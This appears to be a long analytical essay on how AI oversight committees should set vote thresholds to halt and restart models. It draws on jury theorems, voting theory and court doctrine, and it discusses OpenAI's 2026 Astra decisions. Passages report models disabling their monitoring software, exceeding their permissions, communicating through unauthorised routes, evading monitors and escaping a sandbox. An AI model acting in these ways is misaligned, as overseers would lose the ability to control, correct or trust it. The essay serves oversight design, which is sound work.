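Start with a single official. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, F the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed danger. If she halts the system, her expected loss is (1 − p) × F, because the halt is a mistake only if the system was safe. If she lets it run, her expected loss is p × M. Halting is the better choice when p × M is the larger of the two, which simplifies to:

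p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a false stop, an official should halt the system once she thinks the chance of danger is above 1 in 20, or 5 percent. If it is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2 percent, and at 500 times it is 0.2 percent. She can therefore be right to stop a system that she thinks is probably safe.

The formula's weak point is its inputs, because nobody can reliably estimate how bad it would be for a model to escape human control, and people disagree widely about how much a lost lead over competitors matters. But only the ratio of M to F matters, and a rough ratio is often enough. The formula also helps a group identify what it disagrees about. Two members who disagree about a halt may agree on the probability of danger and differ only on how bad each outcome would be. Another test will not settle that disagreement.

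### From one judge to five

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that it applies to a majority vote between two options. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to be right. If each member is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time in a group of three, 84 percent in a group of five and 92 percent in a group of eleven. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote in a group of five is right only 32 percent of the time.

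*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when the two possibilities, here a safe or a dangerous model, are equally likely. But most models that raise an alarm may be safe, and a missed danger may do far more harm than a false stop, so a different rule may be better. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived a general rule for a committee of fixed size choosing between two options. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) explain in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that the best decision depends on the members' abilities, the probability of danger before anyone votes, and the harm from each kind of error. When the members are equally able, the rule is a required number of votes.

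The table assumes five independent members, each right 70 percent of the time whether the model is dangerous or safe, and a 10 percent chance of danger before they look at the evidence. For each stop threshold, it gives the error rates and the range of cost ratios for which that threshold is best.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous model keeps running | Safe model stops | Best when M/F is about |
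|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 83% | 114 to 622 |
| 2 | 3% | 47% | 21 to 114 |
| 3 | 16% | 16% | 4 to 21 |
| 4 | 47% | 3% | 0.7 to 4 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The last column is calculated from the odds of danger, which start at 1 to 9. Each vote to stop multiplies them by 7/3, because a member is 7/3 times as likely to see signs of danger in a dangerous model as in a safe one. Each vote to continue divides them by 7/3. Friday's vote, with two members for stopping and three for continuing, leaves the odds at 1 to 21, or a probability of 4.5 percent. Two votes therefore justify a halt only if a missed danger is more than 21 times as bad as a false stop.

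At a ratio of 19, the best threshold is three votes, with an average loss of 0.46 times the loss from a false stop, only slightly better than 0.48 for a threshold of two. At 50, a threshold of two is clearly better, with an average loss of 0.58 compared with 0.96 for three. At 500, a single vote should be enough to stop the model, but the average loss of 0.87 is barely below the 0.90 from halting every model without a vote. Above a ratio of about 622, even a unanimous vote by these five members that the model was safe would not be enough reassurance to keep it running.

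A group that used the right threshold would often look incompetent. Out of 100 such cases, 10 involve a dangerous model. A threshold of three would catch about 8 of them and halt about 15 of the 90 safe models. A threshold of two would catch nearly all 10 but halt 42 safe ones. Most halts would be mistakes under either threshold, so a company that judged its oversight group by the share of halts that proved necessary would push the group to miss more dangerous models.

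The ratio also depends on how long the halt will last. Suppose that the loss from abandoning Friday's model for a year would be a nineteenth of the harm the model might do. The loss from a two-week halt is about a twenty-sixth of that, which raises the ratio of harm to loss from 19 to almost 500. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the harm would occur before the board meets, the halt prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the ratio falls to about 50. On these assumptions the interim halt should require two votes, so Friday's two votes would be enough for it but would not justify stopping the model for a year.

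The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how well such groups judge AI systems. If members were right 90 percent of the time, the best thresholds for ratios of 19, 50 and 500 would be three, three and two votes. If they were right 60 percent of the time, the best thresholds would be two votes for a ratio of 19 and one for 50, while at 500 the group would do better to halt every time. When missing a danger is worse than halting needlessly, less accurate members need a lower threshold for stopping, because their votes to continue are weaker evidence that the system is safe.

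### What a vote should mean

A group with the right threshold can still get the wrong result if it asks its members the wrong question. Suppose the chair asks whether the model is more likely dangerous than safe. Each member starts with a 10 percent estimate of danger and is wrong 30 percent of the time. A member who sees signs of danger should therefore raise her estimate to only 21 percent, so she would have to answer no. All five members could see signs of danger and still answer no, even though their combined evidence would put the chance of danger at 88 percent.

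Asking members what they would do if they were deciding alone can fail in the opposite direction. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as halting unnecessarily, a lone official should halt the model when the probability of danger reaches 2 percent. Even a member with reassuring evidence would put that probability at 4.5 percent, so every member would vote to halt and the vote would be useless. The two-vote threshold already accounts for how harmful a missed danger would be, and members who also account for it in their votes count it twice. The chair should instead ask whether each member's evidence points toward danger or away from it.

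Members could also state a probability, which would distinguish slight worry from near certainty. The group would then need a way to combine the estimates, and a member who wanted a particular result could exaggerate her estimate.

### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the five-member example. The members probably work for the same company, read the same test report and listen to the same engineers. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and independence are in basic tension. A shared briefing, for instance, makes members better informed but also exposes them all to the same error.

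Suppose that half the time all five members adopt the conclusion of a briefing that is right 70 percent of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time, but requiring only one vote to stop would now miss 15 percent of dangers, up from 0.2 percent when members always judge independently. A unanimous vote to continue would lower the chance of danger from 10 percent to 3.7 percent, compared with 0.16 percent if members were independent. A 3.7 percent chance is too high to let the model run if a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false stop. A four-to-one vote to continue would be more reassuring, leaving a 0.9 percent chance of danger, because the dissent shows that the members did not all copy the briefing.

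Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, developed a more general version. In their model, each member's judgment depends on a factor shared by everyone and a factor specific to that member, and adding members removes only the errors caused by the individual factors. The correlation between members' errors ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If each member is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, their formula implies that a majority vote of even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 25 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one person. Near a correlation of 1, every voting threshold gives effectively the same result because members almost always vote the same way.

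The researchers tested the theory on 174,384 votes by 28 language models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. When the researchers asked the same model several times, the typical correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced the model's losses. An oversight group that asks one AI system to review an incident three times therefore learns little more than it would by asking once.

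Li and Hai then chose thresholds using half of the test items and measured the results on the other half. On their scale, simple majorities lost an average of 60.25 points. Setting the threshold by the harm from each type of error, while treating the models as independent, reduced this loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlated errors as well reduced it to 50.77. Accounting for harm therefore produced more than four-fifths of the improvement, even though allowing for correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases. The study tested language models on questions with known answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a human committee assessing a new kind of danger. But a group that doesn't know how its members' errors are correlated can still get much of the benefit by first considering how harmful each type of error would be.

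The best way to reduce shared mistakes is to give members separate evidence. One member could read the original records before hearing the engineers' explanation, and another could talk to an outside evaluator. Adding two more employees who attend the same briefing would help much less.

### How the rule changes the votes

The threshold itself may also change how members vote. In the 1990s, economists began to study voters who consider when their own vote matters. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts that Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that honest voting is often not the best strategy, even under Condorcet's other assumptions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

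The same reasoning applies to a halt that requires all five votes. A member's vote then matters only if the other four have voted to stop. If four colleagues see danger and she does not, their combined evidence puts the chance of danger at 59 percent, so she should vote for the halt despite her own evidence. But the others can reason the same way, which makes their votes weaker evidence. At a cost ratio of 19, when no member wants to change how she votes given how the others vote, members with reassuring evidence vote to stop 94 percent of the time, and the group halts 80 percent of safe models. If every member voted honestly, it would halt 0.2 percent.

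If one vote is enough for a halt, members have the opposite incentive. A member who sees signs of danger changes the outcome only if her four colleagues have seen none, and in that case the chance of danger is 0.9 percent. At a ratio of 19, she should sometimes not vote to halt. In the stable pattern that results, members act on signs of danger about two-thirds of the time, and the share of missed dangers rises from 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Giving everyone the power to stop a model may therefore add less protection than one would expect from the table.

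These distortions come from choosing the wrong threshold. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that when people share the same goals, reporting their own evidence honestly is rational only if the group uses the best available threshold. At a ratio of 19, a member of a group that needs three votes has no reason to vote against her evidence. Their 2007 paper adds that the best threshold is the same whether members vote honestly or strategically, so a company can choose one without guessing how members will behave. This result no longer holds once some members can be more confident than others.

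In experiments, individuals seem to reason as the theory predicts, but the effect on the group is less certain. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put groups of three and six in a position like a jury's. When the rule required unanimity, many participants voted to convict against their own evidence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict.

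Discussion may matter more than the voting threshold. If five people have the same aims and tell one another everything they know, they should reach the same conclusion under any rule. In experiments published in 2011, Goeree and Yariv found that different voting rules led to different results when participants could not talk before voting. Discussion reduced those differences and improved decisions, even in groups with conflicting interests.

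An oversight group should therefore talk before it votes, but laboratory discussions among strangers lack some of the pressures people face at a company. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that members may hesitate to express unpopular views, and that inexperienced members can defer too much to experienced or eloquent ones. A group can reduce both problems by having each member write down a first judgment before the discussion, so the record shows who changed her mind.

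### The power to stop alone

Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when several people can each take the same action alone. If their judgments vary, the person who most overestimates the value of acting is likely to act, even if everyone else thinks it would be a mistake. A mistaken action becomes more likely as the number of people who can take it grows.

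In the table's first row, any one of five members can stop the model, and the group stops a safe model 83 percent of the time. A larger group can do worse even if its members are much more careful. If any one of 300 employees could stop a model, and each had only a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one false stop would be 95 percent.

The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give more weight to what the others think before acting alone. That is good advice for somebody about to publish dangerous research, which can't be undone, but it could be harmful in an emergency, because an engineer who first checks whether her colleagues agree may act too late.

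A better answer is to limit how long one person's stop lasts, such as to one hour in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, because a company can tolerate many false stops if each is short. The number of people who can stop a run still matters. If 300 employees each stopped it for an hour twice a year, the run would lose 600 hours, or 25 days.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to restarting. If any one of five executives can restart a halted model, the most optimistic of them decides, and the consequences may be irreversible. The reasons for letting one person stop a system therefore don't justify letting one person restart it.

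### Why restarting can take more votes

When a group requires more votes to restart a model than to stop it, some of the difference is needed for consistency rather than extra caution. If two members of a group of five halt a model, the other three may have wanted it to run. If three votes were enough to restart it, those three could reverse the halt a minute later on the same evidence. A stop threshold of two therefore requires a restart threshold of at least four. If one vote can halt the model, restarting it should take all five, and if a halt takes three votes, three are enough to lift it.

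A larger gap than this, such as three votes to stop and four to restart, does make the rules more cautious about restarting. If two members are worried and three are not, a running model keeps running, but a halted one stays halted. One reason to accept this is that something went wrong before the halt, so the chance of danger is higher than for an ordinary model. Another is that engineers may be about to learn the cause, which makes waiting another few days more valuable. Repeatedly switching a model on and off also disrupts everyone who depends on it.

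Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority both to resume training and to pass each of the project's safety checkpoints. If a five-member board required four votes, any two members could keep a model from going further. This rule would work much like one that lets two members stop a model, except that nobody has to propose a halt.

The main objection to a high restart threshold is that a minority can keep a system switched off indefinitely. Two of the five members could refuse every restart, either because no evidence would satisfy them or because they want something else, such as control over another project. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* finds a similar problem in a model of large committees, where unanimity causes excessive delay and too small a majority approves bad proposals. Members in that model gain different amounts from each proposal, so the result fits a board whose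 members have different interests better than one whose members only interpret the evidence differently.

Under the cost formula, two votes were enough for a two-week halt because it cost little, but a year-long halt costs much more and, on the earlier figures, needs three. The rules could therefore let two members impose a halt until the board meets and require three votes to extend it. A minority could then stop the model long enough for an investigation but could not keep it off indefinitely. This is riskier if the danger could be catastrophic, since the ratio may remain above 21 even for a long halt. In that case, the rules should keep the threshold at two and send a deadlock to the wider body.

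In *Part III* of a study of AI chips that enforce rules on their users, Aarne and Petrie (2025) address the same problem among countries. Under their basic plan, a few major states or blocs must all approve any change to the rules, so each has a veto. Every set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip with expired rules locks down. One state could then disable everyone's chips by refusing to agree to new rules. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules while talks continue.

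They point out that the number of states needed for an extension can cause trouble if it is too low or too high. If one state could extend the old rules alone, it might agree to stricter ones in public and secretly keep some chips on the old version. If an extension needed too many signatures, a small group could again withhold theirs to make demands of the others. With only three states, even a simple majority lets any two make demands of the third. A small oversight group would have the same difficulty, because two colleagues who coordinate have a lot of power in a group of three.

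Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting vetoes, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity and should perhaps go ahead only if every major party consents. They think this would be more workable if a veto stopped research on new systems but left existing services running. Alternatively, a restrictive minimum that still permits small computations could replace rules when they expire, much as the Friday model could come back without its tools when its halt expires.

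The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Aarne and Petrie note that when every party must approve a new restriction, the party most tolerant of risk sets the level of caution for all. The most cautious party sets it if a restart needs everyone's approval. Critch and Krueger's proposals range from shutdown by consensus to shutdown by any single overseer. They compare shared control to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member objects strongly enough. The objection may point to a wider problem that the others have missed. But a hiring committee can move on to the next candidate, while a company may have spent a year and a great deal of money on the model it wants to restart.

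A group can also give its members a veto alongside an ordinary vote. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* describes a 2018 paper in which Bouton and colleagues argue that majority rule with veto power beats unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose an option. A member with mild doubts about a restart could vote against it and accept being outvoted, while one who had seen clear evidence of danger could block it. To discourage casual vetoes, the group could require a written reason and send each veto to the board.

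### Absent members, abstentions and ties

Most rules give little guidance on absent members, although absences can change the result more than a change of threshold. Suppose a halt needs three votes however many members take part. Each absence then has the same effect as a vote to continue. With all five members present, the group misses 16 percent of dangers. With four it misses 35 percent, and with three it misses 66 percent, because all three must vote to halt.

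Recusal creates the same problem, because if the member who led the model's training steps aside, the group loses a possible vote to stop as well as a possible vote to continue. Management could weaken a group by pressing for its most worried member to be recused, so management should not decide who must step aside. Critch and Krueger imagine a service that helps overseers resolve disagreements and might detect when a conflict of interest is affecting someone's view of a risk. It could then prompt that person to reflect, or recommend recusal.

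A better rule sets a separate threshold for each number of voters. The thresholds below are best when members are right 70 percent of the time and the prior chance of danger is 10 percent.

| M/F | Five vote | Four vote | Three vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 to stop | 2 to stop | 2 to stop |
| 50 | 2 to stop | 1 to stop | 1 to stop |
| 500 | 1 to stop | Halt without a vote | Halt without a vote |

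The bottom row is the most useful in an emergency. When missing a danger would be extremely harmful, three or four members can't give enough assurance to keep the model running. If the group can't reach its quorum in such a case, it should halt the model automatically until more members can be found. For less serious dangers, an automatic halt would be excessive, and the company could call in alternates instead.

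Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017) find in *A note on the possible advantage of size flexibility in committees* that when the number of voters varies, a unanimity rule may perform better on average than a simple majority, even though the majority does better in a group of fixed size. This is a reason to test any proposed threshold against the attendance a group actually gets, though it does not make unanimity a good rule for halting a dangerous system.

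An abstention has much the same effect as an absence if the rule counts only votes to stop. Members of large electorates often abstain because one vote is unlikely to matter. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies voters who stay away when the burden of voting outweighs their estimate of their own influence, and finds that in some conditions only people for whom voting is no burden take part. This is a much smaller problem in the five-member example committee, where a member decides the result about 26 percent of the time under majority rule. An abstention there more likely means that the member is unsure or wants to avoid blame.

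Abstaining can even improve a decision if members differ in skill. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee with three members who are right 80 percent of the time and two who are right 65 percent of the time. Under majority rule with honest voting, the group is right 89.0 percent of the time. The best rule gives the two weaker members half a vote each and is right 90.2 percent of the time. The weaker members can produce the same result under majority rule if they vote when their evidence favors one option and abstain when it favors the other, which in effect halves their weight.

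The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, and it requires everyone to know who the weaker members are. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* gives the ideal weights, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in the 1980s. A member who is right with probability q should get a weight proportional to log(q / (1 − q)), so a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time should outvote two colleagues who are right 70 percent of the time, but not three. Few oversight groups could calculate these weights reliably, because they decide few cases and often never learn whether a halted model was dangerous. Equal votes are probably good enough if the specialist speaks before the others decide.

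A group needs a rule for ties only if it has an even number of members and requires half of them plus one to stop the system. If two votes out of four are enough, a two-to-two split stops it. A committee that considers a wrong halt as bad as a wrong decision to continue could break ties at random, but then a fourth member does not make the group more accurate. Three members who are each right 70 percent of the time reach the right decision 78.4 percent of the time, and so do four who toss a coin when they tie. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) nevertheless gives a justification for majority voting in even-sized groups when members' abilities differ and are not common knowledge. For a brief halt, letting a tie stop the system is usually the safer choice. Giving the chair a deciding vote works less well if management appoints the chair.

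### Ballots and the order of voting

When members vote aloud in turn, the first votes can decide the result. Suppose each member of the earlier group of five, with a cost ratio of 19, votes for what she would do after weighing her own evidence and the votes she has heard. If the first member votes to halt, the second should follow even if her own evidence is reassuring, because the two readings cancel out and leave the chance of danger at the original 10 percent, above the 5 percent at which a halt is worthwhile. The remaining members are in the same position. If the first two vote to continue, everyone after them should do the same. A unanimous vote may therefore reflect the evidence of only one or two members.

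Anderson and Holt produced such chains in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Participants each saw one draw in private, then took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Many ignored their own evidence and followed the earlier guesses, which was the right choice if those guesses were informative, but some of the chains led to the wrong urn.

When members vote in writing at the same time, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague who has already voted. The members can still discuss the evidence beforehand and explain their votes afterward. If a group prefers to vote aloud, the most junior member should go first and the chair last, for the same reason.

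Whether to keep the ballots secret is a separate decision that depends on whom the members fear. A member who reports to the executive in charge of the release may vote more honestly if that executive never learns how she voted. But with anonymous ballots, nobody can learn which members judge well, check whether someone with a conflict of interest voted, or give a specialist's vote more weight. Secrecy is also easily lost in a group of five, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

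A reasonable compromise is to record each member's vote and reasons and show them to the wider body, but not to management. Members would then answer to the people who review the halt, and the managers whose release they delayed would see only the result. The record should include the vote count because the board ought to treat a halt that only two of the five members supported differently from one that all five supported.

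## Agreeing on reasons: narrow and broad grounds

A board can see from the vote count how many members wanted a halt, but engineers also need to know what to fix before the model can run again. That depends on the group's reasons, and people who agree that a model should stop often disagree about why.

### When votes and reasons conflict

Suppose an oversight group has three members: a security engineer, a lawyer, and a researcher who studies whether models do what people intend. All three vote to halt a model. The engineer thinks it may be capable of very damaging cyberattacks. The researcher doubts that, but has seen it exceed the permissions its users gave it. The lawyer thinks both concerns are exaggerated and worries instead that staff can no longer follow the model's reasoning well enough to supervise it. The vote is unanimous, but each reason has only one supporter. If the rules required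 a majority for at least one reason, the model would keep running even though all three members want to halt it.

The US Supreme Court reached a decision like this in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). By five votes to four, it upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., bring certain lawsuits in federal court. Three justices in the majority relied on Congress's power over the District, and the other two thought the District counted as a state. Six of the nine justices rejected the first argument, and seven rejected the second.

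A different conflict can arise when a halt requires two findings. Suppose the same three people work under a rule that halts a model only if it has crossed a capability threshold and its safeguards are insufficient.

| Member | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards insufficient? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

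Under the rule, the two majority findings together require a halt. But only the engineer accepts both findings, so a direct vote to halt fails. The decision therefore depends on whether members vote on the reasons or on the halt itself.

In work published from 1986 on, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analyzed this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends well beyond courts and majority voting. No rule can guarantee that a group's answers will be consistent if it accepts any consistent opinions the members may hold, counts the members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Most groups deal with this by giving priority to either the reasons or the result.

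Voting on the reasons catches more dangers than voting on the result, but it also causes more false stops. Suppose each member judges each finding correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the other members and of the other finding. If both findings are true, the group should halt the model, and it does so 61 percent of the time by voting on the reasons and 49 percent by voting on the result. If the model has crossed the threshold but its safeguards are adequate, the group wrongly halts it 17 percent of the time by voting on the reasons and 11 percent by voting on the result.

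The number of votes needed for a halt matters more than this choice. If a single vote on the result were enough, the group would catch 87 percent of the dangerous models, but it would also halt 51 percent of the models that had crossed the threshold but had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has the SAG consider thresholds and safeguards separately, but it includes no rule for combining members' answers. The SAG's chair, who makes the final decision within the group, could therefore settle a conflict like the one in the table either way.

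If the group answers the questions one after the other, the lawyer also has to decide, once she has lost the vote on the threshold, whether to accept the majority's finding when she votes on the halt. Justice Anthony Kennedy faced this choice in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case. He did not think the police had coerced the defendant's confession, but a majority of the Supreme Court did. He accepted their finding for the purpose of deciding the case, concluded that the confession had affected the verdict, and voted to overturn the conviction. If the lawyer did the same, the halt would pass two to one.

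Rewording a question can also remove the conflict. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A lawyer who thinks a model probably hasn't crossed a threshold may still agree that nobody can rule it out. She and the engineer would then accept both findings, and the halt would pass.

Voting on reasons also gives members a motive to misstate their views. The researcher in the table, who wants the model to continue, could get her way by voting that it has not crossed the threshold, although she believes it has. That would put a false finding on record, which would affect more than this decision because OpenAI requires stronger security controls during development for models at the High level.

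Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges vote on which method to use in each case. But in a small group discussing one model, everyone could see which method leads to a halt and would probably vote for the method that gives the outcome they want. The group should therefore choose its method before it has a case.

For an interim halt, voting on the halt itself is usually better than voting on the reasons for it, because it is quick and works even when no reason has a majority. The group can then record a separate vote on each finding. If those findings would require a halt that the members have just rejected, the group should at least restrict the model and refer the conflict to the board.

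### From several reasons to one justification

The Friday result, in which a model switched off its monitoring software, could worry the engineer because it shows hacking skill, the researcher because it shows disobedience, and the lawyer because it means a loss of supervision. The three could justify a halt in four ways.

- They could give a minimal reason that all three accept, such as that the model switched off its monitor in 3 runs out of 50 and nobody can explain why. Engineers would know where to begin, but an explanation might not satisfy a member whose real concern was something else.

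- They could list their reasons as alternatives. The list would have to specify whether each reason is enough by itself, because that affects the restart. If two votes can restart the model, the engineers need to satisfy only two of the three members. If a restart takes all three, they have to deal with every reason on the list, including those that most of the group rejects.

- Each member could write a separate opinion. The board would get an accurate picture of the disagreement, but the engineers might not know which opinion they have to satisfy.

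- They could give no reason. This is the fastest option and reveals nothing to an attacker, so it may suit the first hour. After that, the engineers would have to guess what to fix and the board would have to investigate from the beginning. The SAG is not supposed to use this option when it makes recommendations about a release, because OpenAI requires it to give Leadership its rationale.

In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for the kind of agreement people reach on a minimal reason. People often agree on what to do in a particular case, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. For instance, two people can support protecting an endangered species even if one values the species for its own sake and the other wants to use it for medical research. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with very different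 convictions make decisions together. They also spare the losing side from hearing that its basic beliefs are wrong.

He contrasted these agreements with consensus on an abstract principle that leaves the particular case open. For example, everyone at an AI company could agree that "models must stay under human control" and still disagree about whether to end employees' access to the model.

Sunstein acknowledged that agreement on a modest reason can be wrong and may break down in the next case. Our three members can agree to halt the Friday model, but they would probably split over a model that obeys its instructions and is very good at hacking.

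In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court set a rule for finding common ground when a majority of justices agree on the result but not on the reasoning. Lower courts should follow the position of the justices who supported the judgment "on the narrowest grounds." The views of justices who dissented from the result do not count.

The *Marks* case depended on an earlier decision about an allegedly obscene book. Three justices thought that a state could ban such a book only if, among other things, it had no redeeming social value at all. Two others thought the Constitution never allowed such bans. The two would protect any book that the three would protect, so five justices supported the three's position whenever it protected a book.

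In 1991 a federal appeals court concluded that the method works only when one opinion is "a logical subset of other, broader opinions." The method therefore fails for the cyberattack and disobedience grounds. Neither is narrower than the other, because a model can be capable of cyberattacks or disobedient without being both.

*Rapanos v. United States* (2006) shows how much trouble disagreement over reasons can cause. The Supreme Court split over which wetlands federal law protects. Four justices required a continuous surface connection to a larger body of water. Justice Kennedy, whose vote they needed for a majority, required a significant effect on navigable waters. Some wetlands would pass one test and fail the other. Some appeals courts then applied Kennedy's test, while others held that a wetland was protected if it passed either one. The Supreme Court did not settle the question until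 2023.

An oversight group can avoid most of this trouble by asking members about their reasons before the meeting ends. The chair can ask each member who voted for the halt whether they would still want the model off if the engineers showed that the cyberattack result was a mistake. The answers show which reasons matter to the outcome, so nobody has to work that out later from three opinions.

### The case for each kind of ground

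A narrow ground is a reason limited to one finding about one system, such as the Friday model's 3 bad runs. A broad ground also applies to other systems, such as the rule "no model that has interfered with its own monitoring may run commands." Breadth is separate from philosophical depth, as Sunstein points out. The rule about commands covers many models but doesn't depend on any theory of what AI systems are or what people owe one another.

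Narrow grounds are easier to agree on. Five tired people can confirm that a model disabled its monitor, but they are unlikely to settle what their company may train. With a narrow ground, though, they may have to repeat the argument over the next model, and nobody may notice that several odd results have the same cause. If the board had already adopted a broad rule, the group could act even faster, because it would only have to decide whether the rule applies.

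A narrow ground also leaves the board less to overturn. If the board disagrees, it rejects one finding about one model, and the group's other decisions stand. But if the halt rests on a single finding and the engineers discover that the test behind it was faulty, the group has no other stated reason to keep the model off, even if its members had several. Listing a second, independent finding about the same model protects against this without making the ground much broader.

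Narrow grounds make it much easier to tell when a model can restart, because the engineers find the cause, fix it and run the test again. Supporters of broad grounds would answer that a company can pass such a test with a quick patch and leave the danger in place. This happened at OpenAI in July, when the company rebuilt a crashed server and within days its agents found another way to communicate. A broader ground, such as the agents' ability to communicate without permission by any route, would have required a search for other routes.

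Broad conditions can be very hard to satisfy, though, or even to understand. In September, OpenAI promised to resume training once it was "confident" in its safeguards. This condition covered much more than one patch, but nobody outside the company could tell what would meet it. A group that adopts a broad ground should turn it into a test whose result somebody can check.

The best argument for broad grounds may be that they cover successor models. A halt on GPT-6.1 Astra does not restrict the next version, and *AI #196*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in 6.2, since developers often make a new version to do that. A rule covering the whole family could hold back the repaired model along with the faulty one. A reasonable middle course is to presume that a successor has the same fault until it passes the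 test its predecessor failed.

Broad grounds also help staff plan when they have a clear boundary. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all RL training, and for all evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a team can tell before it starts a run whether the rule applies. Much general language is less useful. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke of an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment," but engineers could not have designed a model to meet that bar from this description.

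A small group should usually halt on the narrowest ground that justifies the halt and send any broader rule to the board as a separate proposal. The group has temporary authority only because someone has to act before the board meets. That reason doesn't do much to justify setting policy for future models, since such policy can usually wait two weeks.

The exception is a danger that many systems already share. A fault in OpenAI's computing environment partly caused the Hugging Face attack, so an order limited to the models that carried out the attack would have left other models running in the same unsafe conditions.

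### Three reasons from 2026

The table shows how a group might have written three of the year's reasons narrowly or broadly. The wording is illustrative and does not come from the companies.

| Concern | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | August's tests do not rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level | No model may use tools until tests rule out the Critical level or its safeguards are adequate |
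| Exceeding authorization | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions too often in a named test | No new model may exceed its permissions more often than its predecessor |
| Hidden reasoning | Monitors caught fewer of this model's evasions than of its predecessor's | No developer may make changes that leave models harder to monitor |

#### "Cannot rule out" the Critical level

OpenAI explained in August that a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in either of two ways. It might find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it might plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Because either is enough, a group can split over the reasons here too. For example, one member might accept only the claim about unknown flaws, another only the claim about new attacks, and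 a third neither. Two of the three would then think the model is Critical, even though a majority rejects each claim.

OpenAI could have removed this ground either by gathering enough evidence to rule out the Critical level or by accepting that Astra was Critical and showing that its safeguards were adequate. It did the latter, and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that the model had crossed the threshold.

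Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

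Once the capability was confirmed, the decision depended on the safeguards, which had to cover both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to choosing an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* does not include those thresholds, so readers can't check whether the safeguards met them.

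Using "cannot rule out" as a reason for a permanent ban would forbid almost every later frontier model, because successors are usually at least as capable. It would also forbid any untested model, since nobody can rule anything out without tests. The phrase works better as a reason to take precautions, which is how OpenAI used it. An oversight group that relies on it should name the evidence that raised the possibility, so that the reason doesn't apply to every model.

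The ground for a halt can also weaken without any change in the model. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. A company could therefore lift a halt because of a competitor's release. An oversight group that had voted only on its own model's test results might not expect this.

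#### Failure to stay within scope

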